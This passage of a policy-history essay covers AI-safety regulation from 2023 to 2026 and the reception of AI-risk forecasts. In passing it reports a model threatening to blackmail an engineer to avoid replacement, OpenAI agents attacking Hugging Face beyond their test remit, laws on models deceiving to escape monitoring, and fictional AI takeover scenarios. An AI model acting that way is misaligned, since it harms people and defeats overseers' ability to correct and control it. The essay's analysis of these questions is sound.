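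The paper's ideas clearly had a way to reach the government, but the government's use of the word "frontier" doesn't prove that they did. Officials had already used the word in their summit announcement of 7 June, a month before the paper appeared. The government also defined frontier AI differently. Anderljung and his co-authors defined a frontier model as one that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, while the government included any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, whether or not it might be dangerous. The paper may have strengthened a focus that ministers had already chosen.

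### What the summit produced

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could pose serious risks, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to cooperate on safety. The declaration imposed no requirements on companies. Its signatories included both the US and China, although some Conservatives had opposed inviting the Chinese government. Ritchie and colleagues consider it the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global risks from AI. Their account is sympathetic, and Anderljung, who co-wrote it, had himself argued for regulating frontier models.

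The AI Safety Institute had more practical importance. The government created it by turning Hogarth's taskforce into a permanent body for testing models, and described it as the first of its kind in the world. Its stated purpose was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a government body to go badly wrong, but found that it worked as quickly as a start-up. Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily, so its work depended on their goodwill.

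The participants also commissioned a regular scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. He and his colleagues presented an interim version at the next summit, in May 2024, and published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. The new report gave many governments a shared review of the research that they could update as the field grew, whereas the discussion paper had been a one-off that one government prepared in a few months.

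Britain still did not pass a law on frontier AI. In a speech before the summit, Sunak said companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules. By February 2024, Sunak's government had accepted that all countries would eventually want such rules, but it introduced none.

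Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise when it set out its plans for Parliament, but did not commit to a bill. Kyle, now the minister responsible, said that AI companies were outspending the British state on innovation, and that ministers should approach them with "a sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing American investment.

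There was still no bill in the autumn of 2026, though members of Parliament had not forgotten the subject. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers*, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence report that more than 100 members of the two Houses had supported their statement by February 2026. That is less than a tenth of all members, and backing a statement commits them to much less than voting for a law.

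## How the policy window of 2023 closed

In the last three months of 2023, the US president signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration and EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models. Later events in the US fit poorly with the view that timing decided which ideas about AI risk succeeded. President Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, although it dated from a time of high attention, and California passed its law on catastrophic risk from AI in September 2025, long after attention had fallen.

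### Biden's order and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concerned matters such as civil rights, workers and privacy. It also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The last is close to the danger that Bostrom, Carlsmith and Ngo had described.

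Companies building such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until officials defined the conditions more precisely, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report where they were. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the main threshold in

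10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

The order's threshold was ten times higher than the EU's. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order probably covered no model then on the market. Companies above the threshold also only had to inform the government, so one with alarming test results could still have released its model.

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His party had promised to do so the previous July. On 23 January he signed another order telling officials to review everything done under the first (Federal Register, 2025). Biden had based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a law on national defence supplies, because Congress had passed nothing on AI safety. This let him impose the duties without a vote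 in Congress, but it also let his successor end them by executive order.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a co-sponsor. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the order and nearly the same definition of a computing cluster, including the network speed. Such specific matches are much better evidence of influence than a shared concern about safety. The bill added the condition that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

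The bill would have required much more than the order did. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and a written protocol for when to do so. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. A developer whose model caused harm could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed.

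The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) reported "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

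This bill died even though it attracted what MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called "a massive amount of media and lobbying attention". The publicity brought the bill's opponents into the debate as well as its supporters.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government had called its meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France hosted the third on 10 and 11 February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Its programme covered work, culture, innovation and AI in the public interest, with safety placed under a broader theme of trust. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI. JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed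 a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the US and Britain did not.

Fading interest in AI risk can explain only part of this. France had already opposed binding rules for models in November 2023, when interest was still high. Two months before the Paris summit, the policy researcher Anton Leicht wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the French government seemed to have made obstructing safety efforts "a central priority". A different host might have kept more of the Bletchley agenda, although Vance would probably have given much the same speech anywhere.

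Work on the International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley, continued regardless. In September 2025, California's legislative staff relied heavily on its first full edition to explain to lawmakers what frontier models might do.

### A narrower law in a quieter year

After his veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. It reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

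The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

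*California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, called the law a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The table shows which ideas passed from one measure to the next.

| Idea | Order of 2023 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes, plus a $100 million cost | Yes, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
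| Safety test results | Reported to the federal government | Kept by the developer | Published in summary by large firms |
| Written safety plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on large computing clusters | Owners report them | Operators check their customers | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | Yes | No |
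| Ability to shut a model down | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |

Disclosure requirements survived, but the provisions that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model did not. Even in SB 53, legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy opponents.

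The table also casts doubt on Newsom's explanation for his veto. He had objected that a threshold based on size would miss dangerous smaller models, but he then signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and exempts firms with lower revenues from most of its duties. SB 53 partly addresses his concern by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year. But the lighter duties and weaker industry opposition probably had more to do with his decision to sign. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none.

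Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used older and newer literature for different purposes, much as British officials had in 2023. They explained how a system can pursue the wrong goal with an example from Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem", one of the twelve works in the pause letter's first footnote. In the example, a program learned to drive a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. They cited recent experiments as evidence that models might resist control, including one in which an Anthropic model that was about to be replaced threatened to blackmail an engineer. They also cited the extinction statement, more than two years after its publication.

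### What lasted and what it covered

| Measure | Did it pass? | Position at the end of 2025 | Response to loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order | Yes, October 2023 | Revoked | Developers reported tests |
| Bletchley agreements | Yes, November 2023 | Institute and scientific report continued; the summits changed theme | Voluntary testing |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, 2024 | In effect, but not yet enforceable | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
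| SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | – | Shutdown, audits and limits on release |
| SB 53 | Yes, September 2025 | Signed, with most provisions due to start on 1 January 2026 | Developers publish plans and report incidents |

How long a measure lasted depended more on its legal form than on when it passed. Biden's executive order and the EU's rules came out of the same period of high attention, but a president could revoke the order alone, whereas repealing the rules would take a majority in Parliament and among national governments. This comparison does not isolate the effect of legal form, because political control also changed more in Washington than in Brussels. Still, Trump would have found a statute much harder to remove.

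By the end of 2025, SB 53 was only three months old and already faced a challenge. On 11 December, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that set out a national AI policy and told the Justice Department to contest state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the outcome would depend on judges or Congress. Later that month, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act. MultiState had suggested in October that coordination between the two states could strengthen their laws against federal challenges.

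None of the measures that passed did much about the deceptive systems that worried Carlsmith and Ngo. A developer can publish a thorough framework, follow it and still be deceived by its model. SB 53 does require developers to report a model that deceives them in order to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, but they can only report deception they notice. SB 1047 would have given the state more power over a model known to be dangerous, but not a reliable way to find one.

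### Leicht's case that the window was too small

Leicht published his assessment in December 2024, after SB 1047's veto and Trump's election. He argued that ChatGPT opened the policy window before AI could do most of the harm that safety advocates feared, so they had to ask for rules on technology that did not yet exist. Such rules burden companies immediately with paperwork and obstacles, while the benefits come later and go unseen because they are disasters that did not happen. To win support, advocates also had to describe frightening scenarios. Leicht thought some officials had come away with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help terrorists make pathogens, and that advocates lost credibility when early tests found little danger.

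Leicht also blamed politics. Safety advocates had joined broad coalitions, such as one in California that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which made it easier to portray them as opponents of technology. Their opponents had organised too, and he expected them to be quicker and more effective next time. He would have concentrated on building government institutes that could test models and earn trust before the next window. He accepted that his argument is weaker if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters as warnings first.

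The threshold of 10²⁶ operations supports his point about timing. In 2023 it applied to future models. By 2025 outside estimates put several released models above it, and California could pass a law about systems that people were already using. The institutes' history also supports his point. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models, and the American body remained after Biden's order ended.

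His warning about credibility looks weaker. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The earlier alarm may have been premature, but California's staff still put biological weapons prominently in their case for SB 53. His prediction about the opposition was half right, since companies and trade groups narrowed the bill but failed to block it.

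The history of SB 53 also counts against his view that early campaigns for binding rules wasted political capital. Newsom set up the working group because he had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener built the new bill on the group's report. Without SB 1047, there might have been no law in 2025. A modest bill might have passed sooner if nobody had tried the ambitious one, but there is no example of that in the record.

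### Were the alignment researchers unprepared?

In the summer of 2023, participants in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place, asked why the alignment community had no public case or policies ready. One explanation they gave was that many in the community had expected a small team to build a powerful AI in obscurity, with superintelligence following within days or weeks. On that assumption, there would be no period of public alarm in which to pass laws, and working with politicians would take time away from technical work.

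Others pointed to a shortage of people. A former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled that around 2019 colleagues had foreseen a damaging split between researchers on AI ethics and AI safety. They had ideas for preventing it, such as having each group visit the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. A participant who worked at an AI company had assumed that demands would grow gradually as more people were persuaded. If he had expected such a sudden change, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

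Dan Hendrycks, however, said in the discussion that he had expected a surge of interest and had cut back his technical research in 2022 to write for wider audiences. He held back one finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4. Another participant rejected the premise, arguing that extinction risk had become respectable so fast because of 20 years of groundwork.

Unpreparedness is a poor explanation for Europe, where Clarke and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute had submitted detailed proposals in 2021. It is more plausible for the United States. Biden's order shows that officials could find workable ideas within a year of ChatGPT's release, but campaigners had no comparable bill that a majority in Congress supported. Wiener introduced SB 1047 only in February 2024, when searches for existential risk had already fallen back. Even so, a bill drafted earlier would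 have faced opposition from the same companies and possibly the same veto. Public support was not the main obstacle either, since majorities in 2023 polls already agreed with the extinction statement.

### Would governments have acted anyway?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, was more optimistic soon after Biden's order. He argued that many stories about AI disaster assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late. Yet within a year there had been a summit, congressional hearings, the extinction statement and the order, even though AI had so far done little harm. Based on the timing, he thought impressive language models had caused the response, rather than special effort by campaigners. He expected rules to become stricter as systems grew more capable and people saw more of their faults. He therefore urged campaigners to worry less about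 whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be good.

Haydn Belfield explained Britain's change of policy in much the same way. Public resistance to deregulation also supports Barnett's argument. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House had already passed the bill with the ban in it.

But rules did not tighten steadily as models improved. At the end of 2025, American developers had far more capable models than in November 2023 but fewer federal duties. "By default" also does not quite describe what happened in California, where advocacy groups sponsored both bills and the same legislator tried twice.

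In his only forecast precise enough to check, Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as rigorous testing in simulations. SB 53 falls short of that because it requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight but lets them choose their own tests.

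## Two authors who published similar arguments before and after ChatGPT

Vice-President JD Vance said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Three months later he told the *New York Times* that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, had published a similar forecast in August 2021. Between 2022 and 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published three versions of the same argument that AI would cause human extinction.

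### A forecast written one year at a time

Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, when he posted *What 2026 looks like* (2021) on LessWrong. He wrote it for a workshop on describing the future in concrete detail. He first wrote a plausible history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and continued year by year up to 2026. He argued that most stories about the future are written backwards from an ending, whereas real events are not directed toward one. He expected the world to diverge quickly from his account.

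He predicted that in 2022 companies would turn language models into chatbots that people enjoyed but intellectuals considered shallow. He expected the largest training run to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations by 2024. In 2025, he thought, developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several copies of a model build on each other's work. He also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories.

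The story contains no catastrophe because it stops in 2026. Kokotajlo explained in a note he added after ChatGPT's release that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, which he had found too hard to write. He worried that readers who expected slow progress had agreed with the published part without noticing where it led.

The post did well among specialists. Kokotajlo later called it his most popular, although the copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum has a score of only 38. LessWrong's podcast feed carried an audio version on 7 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released.

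Few specialists seem to have returned to Kokotajlo's post because of ChatGPT. The post's page lists 28 forum posts and comments linking to it from the 16 months before ChatGPT's release and 29 from the 16 months after. Both counts include some duplicates that were posted on two forums. Forum discussion of AI grew in 2023, so the post's share of it probably fell. By the baseline correction, this is not rediscovery, even though a chatbot had just become famous in roughly the way Kokotajlo described.

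Interest picked up later, with only two links from the rest of 2024 but nine from the first three months of 2025, before "AI 2027" appeared. By then, developers were selling models that reasoned longer before answering, as he had predicted for that year.

### "AI 2027" and the vice-president

Kokotajlo published "AI 2027" on 3 April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The story again runs forwards in time, but this time they supported it with trend data, war games and expert advice. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

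In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. It automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control of its systems, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. The new scenario therefore includes the takeover that Kokotajlo left out in 2021, so the two texts are less closely matched than one would expect from their method.

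More than a million people read "AI 2027" in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) later put the readership in the millions in an interview with Kokotajlo. Neither figure has a source, and 80,000 Hours wants people to worry about AI, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be a very large audience for a forecast of this kind.

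On 15 May the *New York Times* published a long interview with Kokotajlo (Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Ross Douthat interviewed Vance soon afterwards, and Vance said he was worried and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave the US at the mercy of Chinese AI.

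Some supporters were pleased that a vice-president would discuss a pause at all. Others pointed out that Vance had treated a pause mainly as a way to lose to China, as the leaders do in the scenario's first ending. He announced no change of policy, but he had clearly engaged with the argument while his government was trying to remove rules on AI.

### The old post becomes a credential

*AI 2027* used the 2021 post as a reason to take its new scenario seriously. Its summary, which a reader called Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, listed "previous forecasting successes" among the scenario's foundations. Alexander went further in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote of Kokotajlo's predictions, "He got it all right," then listed exceptions, including propaganda that had failed to appear. Alexander had helped write the scenario he was promoting, so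 he had a reason to be generous.

Jonny Spicer, an outside reader, had scored the post that February in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. His yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear and 7 wrong, though he made mistakes in adding up the last two. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 predictions fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. He thought the technical predictions had generally done better than those about society.

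Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was about to publish "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo. Another reader might have reached a different total. For instance, Spicer counted the prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among Kokotajlo's most impressive. A year later, Collier (2026) listed the same prediction among Kokotajlo's misses in an interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

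Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, still found the post "frighteningly accurate". She said she had dismissed parts of "AI 2027" as implausible and that the older post's record made her uneasy about having done so. She was treating the 2021 post as evidence about the 2025 text, which readers could not have done when the post first appeared because they could not yet check its predictions.

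### How both forecasts have scored

| Prediction | Text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2021 | Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip shortage eases in 2024 | 2021 | It continued |
| AI splits the internet into political territories by 2026 | 2021 | It did not |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly use chatbots in 2026 | 2021 | Billions, according to Kokotajlo |
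| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | 2025 | About $20 billion |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | 2025 | No sign of it |

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, "AI 2027", in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February. For each measurable prediction, it divided the actual rate of progress by the rate in the scenario. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though a different way of averaging gave 75% or 84%. The coding test was one of the worst misses, since the best model gained only 2.5 of the 13 percentage points expected. The project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, such as the claim that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

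In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of what they had predicted (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The increase may not mean that progress had caught up, because they had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. At 75% of the predicted pace, companies would automate coding in mid-2027.

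The authors' biggest error was predicting that AI would become much more prominent in the public's mind than the survey they used for grading showed. They suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than it had been a year earlier. But they had just reached an enormous audience, which could easily have led them to overestimate how much everyone else was thinking about AI.

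In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the authors had built accelerating progress into the scenario's forecasting model without enough justification, and that this assumption produced its early dates. The authors have since replaced the model and admitted an error in a graph they had shared. The faulty graph showed the length of coding task that AI could handle growing at about two-thirds of the expected rate, while their corrected model showed it growing almost exactly on schedule.

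*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's post on LessWrong, called the scenario "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary would have happened. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face already makes the second prediction look doubtful.

Another dispute concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters gave their own prediction on this a score of only 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog that had assessed the scenario, someone on their side replied that the low score mostly reflected a new estimate of how little AI had helped at the start of 2025. The forecasters' starting estimate was still wrong, though that may matter less to readers who care about the speed of change.

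None of these scores tests the part of "AI 2027" that frightened people. Kokotajlo told Collier that his 2021 post covered the steps from text prediction to chatbots to agents. He said the new scenario fits several larger changes into less time, so it may be harder to get right. When asked how much his record should count in the new scenario's favour, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

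### Yudkowsky's argument in three versions

Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades when ChatGPT appeared. His three later texts share one argument. As in Ngo's paper, training can leave an AI with goals nobody chose, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would probably turn out this way. It would then take the resources people need to live, and it would be capable enough to win any conflict. Researchers normally learn from failure, but here the first serious failure would kill everyone, so they would have to succeed on their first real attempt.

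| | "AGI Ruin" | *TIME* essay | "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | June 2022 | March 2023 | September 2025 |
| Intended readers | Specialists on LessWrong | The general public | The general public and policymakers |
| Added | Dozens of numbered reasons why alignment is hard | A worldwide ban on large training runs | Parables, a fictional disaster and a fuller case for a treaty |
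| Left out | Any workable political plan | Most of the technical argument | Most of the jargon |

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI, because powerful chips were everywhere and knowledge of how to use them kept spreading. He thought somebody would need to use an early, limited AGI for a "pivotal act" that prevented everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, though he said this exaggerated what was needed. He saw no realistic plan for getting that far safely.

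The post became one of the highest-rated in LessWrong's history and drew hundreds of comments. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied two weeks later with a list of agreements and a longer list of disagreements. He agreed that AI could well take over. Yudkowsky had argued that methods that work on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on stronger ones, but Christiano expected abilities to grow gradually, so researchers could learn from weaker systems and use them to help with alignment. Members of DeepMind's alignment team published their views on Yudkowsky's list that August, and several doubted that a pivotal act was necessary. The argument had a serious readership before ChatGPT, but almost all of it was in one field.

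*TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay on 29 March 2023, a day after the pause letter became public. He had refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the ban. Nine months earlier he had dismissed a general halt as unworkable. His view of the danger had hardly changed, but his proposed remedy had, so a reader who preferred the essay to the forum post may have been responding to the new remedy as well as the timing.

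The next day, a Fox News reporter at the White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the president's spokesperson whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. She joked about the reporter's delivery, then said the administration had a process for managing AI risks. Critics focused on the air strikes and accused Yudkowsky of encouraging violence. He replied that he meant governments enforcing an international agreement, not private attacks.

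His book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, came out on 16 September 2025. They compared AI development with space probes and nuclear reactors, where engineers cannot easily correct a mistake once it matters. They also told a story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control and destroys humanity. They argued that governments should agree by treaty to stop the race and should monitor even small clusters of advanced chips. They put many of the technical details and replies to objections on a website, so that interested readers could find them without the book becoming slower for everyone else.

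Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed the book, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Reviewers disagreed sharply. *The Guardian* found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual.

Collier, who takes AI risk seriously, also reviewed the book critically. She thought its claim that humanity would get only one attempt assumed a sudden leap in AI ability, and that the book did not properly defend this assumption. Defenders replied that even gradual progress must at some point move from systems that cannot overpower humanity to systems that can. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued over much the same point in 2022, and over the next three years the specialists' dispute changed far less than the readership.

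### More readers while officials looked elsewhere

"AI 2027" and the book reached very large audiences, even though both came out after governments had turned towards investment and competition. If public and official attention determined how many people read a warning, the *TIME* essay should have been the most widely read of the five works, and these two should have done much worse.

They may not have reached more people than the essay did. *TIME* has millions of readers, but nobody has published comparable figures for the essay and the book. A place on a bestseller list is also weak evidence of how many people finished a book, and MIRI had asked supporters to order early to help the book get there. Both the essay and the book clearly had more readers than the two forum posts. The attention shock in 2023 also brought the essay immediate attention at the White House, while publicity for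 the book had to come from its own promotion.

By 2025, ordinary people were using chatbots every day, so the public could be interested in AI even when a government was not. Stronger models are therefore a plausible explanation for Kokotajlo's later success. In 2021 he had to ask readers to imagine the chatbots, but by 2025 he could start from products they already knew. Capability alone explains less about the *TIME* essay, because GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks and Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on anything it could do.

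Kokotajlo had also become better known. He joined OpenAI after writing the first forecast and left in 2024 because he had lost confidence in its commitment to safety, according to the notes to Douthat's interview. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, and newspapers covered the dispute. But Yudkowsky's work also moved from a forum to a mass readership, and he never worked at a leading laboratory. Leaving OpenAI may therefore have helped Kokotajlo a great deal without being necessary for reaching a mass readership.

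Co-authors and publicity helped both men's later work. Alexander rewrote much of "AI 2027" in a livelier style and had a large readership of his own. The *New York Times* covered the scenario on the day it came out, and he and Kokotajlo discussed it on a popular podcast. Yudkowsky had a co-author, a major publisher and a professional publicity campaign. Both men's earlier forum posts had none of this. Neither published a polished, well-promoted version of his argument before ChatGPT, so it is impossible to say how well one would have done.

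By 2025, many more people were also ready to share such work. Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, observed that "AI 2027" resembled the default forecast in well-informed circles, and that these circles had been far smaller in 2021. Many of their newer members had arrived through the debates of 2023. Yudkowsky gave long podcast interviews and a TED talk that spring. The attention shock may therefore have helped the 2025 works indirectly, by attracting readers who stayed interested after governments had turned to other matters.

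That account fits the links to Kokotajlo's first post better than a simple effect of ChatGPT does. Specialists cited the post no more often in the months after ChatGPT's release than in the months before. Interest rose only when the years he had described arrived, and most of the public heard of the post when he published something new.

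## The incidents and calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, alarm about AI came from new abilities and misbehaving systems rather than from a popular product. In April, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had asked them to target the company. AFP reported that hundreds of agents took part (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026).

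The attack fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's launch did. It was unscheduled, and although it did little damage, it showed that much worse was possible. Calls for a slowdown soon followed. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 9 September that the policy window was open, and three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

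### From 13 signatures to more than 1,000

An earlier warning came in 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risk. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the 2026 letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. A copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 signatories withheld their names. The total later reached 1,324, according to the software developer and blogger Willison.

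These letters asked for different things, and signing them carried different risks. The employees who signed in 2024 were criticising their employers. In 2026 Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees may well have become more worried after the breach, but many more people will sign a letter that their chief executive supports.

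Support also varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond human control. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

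Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought this far too mild. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or the end of humanity, so readers and signatories might understand it differently. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, so that people with different views of the danger could all sign. The 2023 extinction statement made the same trade-off.

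### What the new appeals asked for

| Document | Request | Addressed to | Means of checking |
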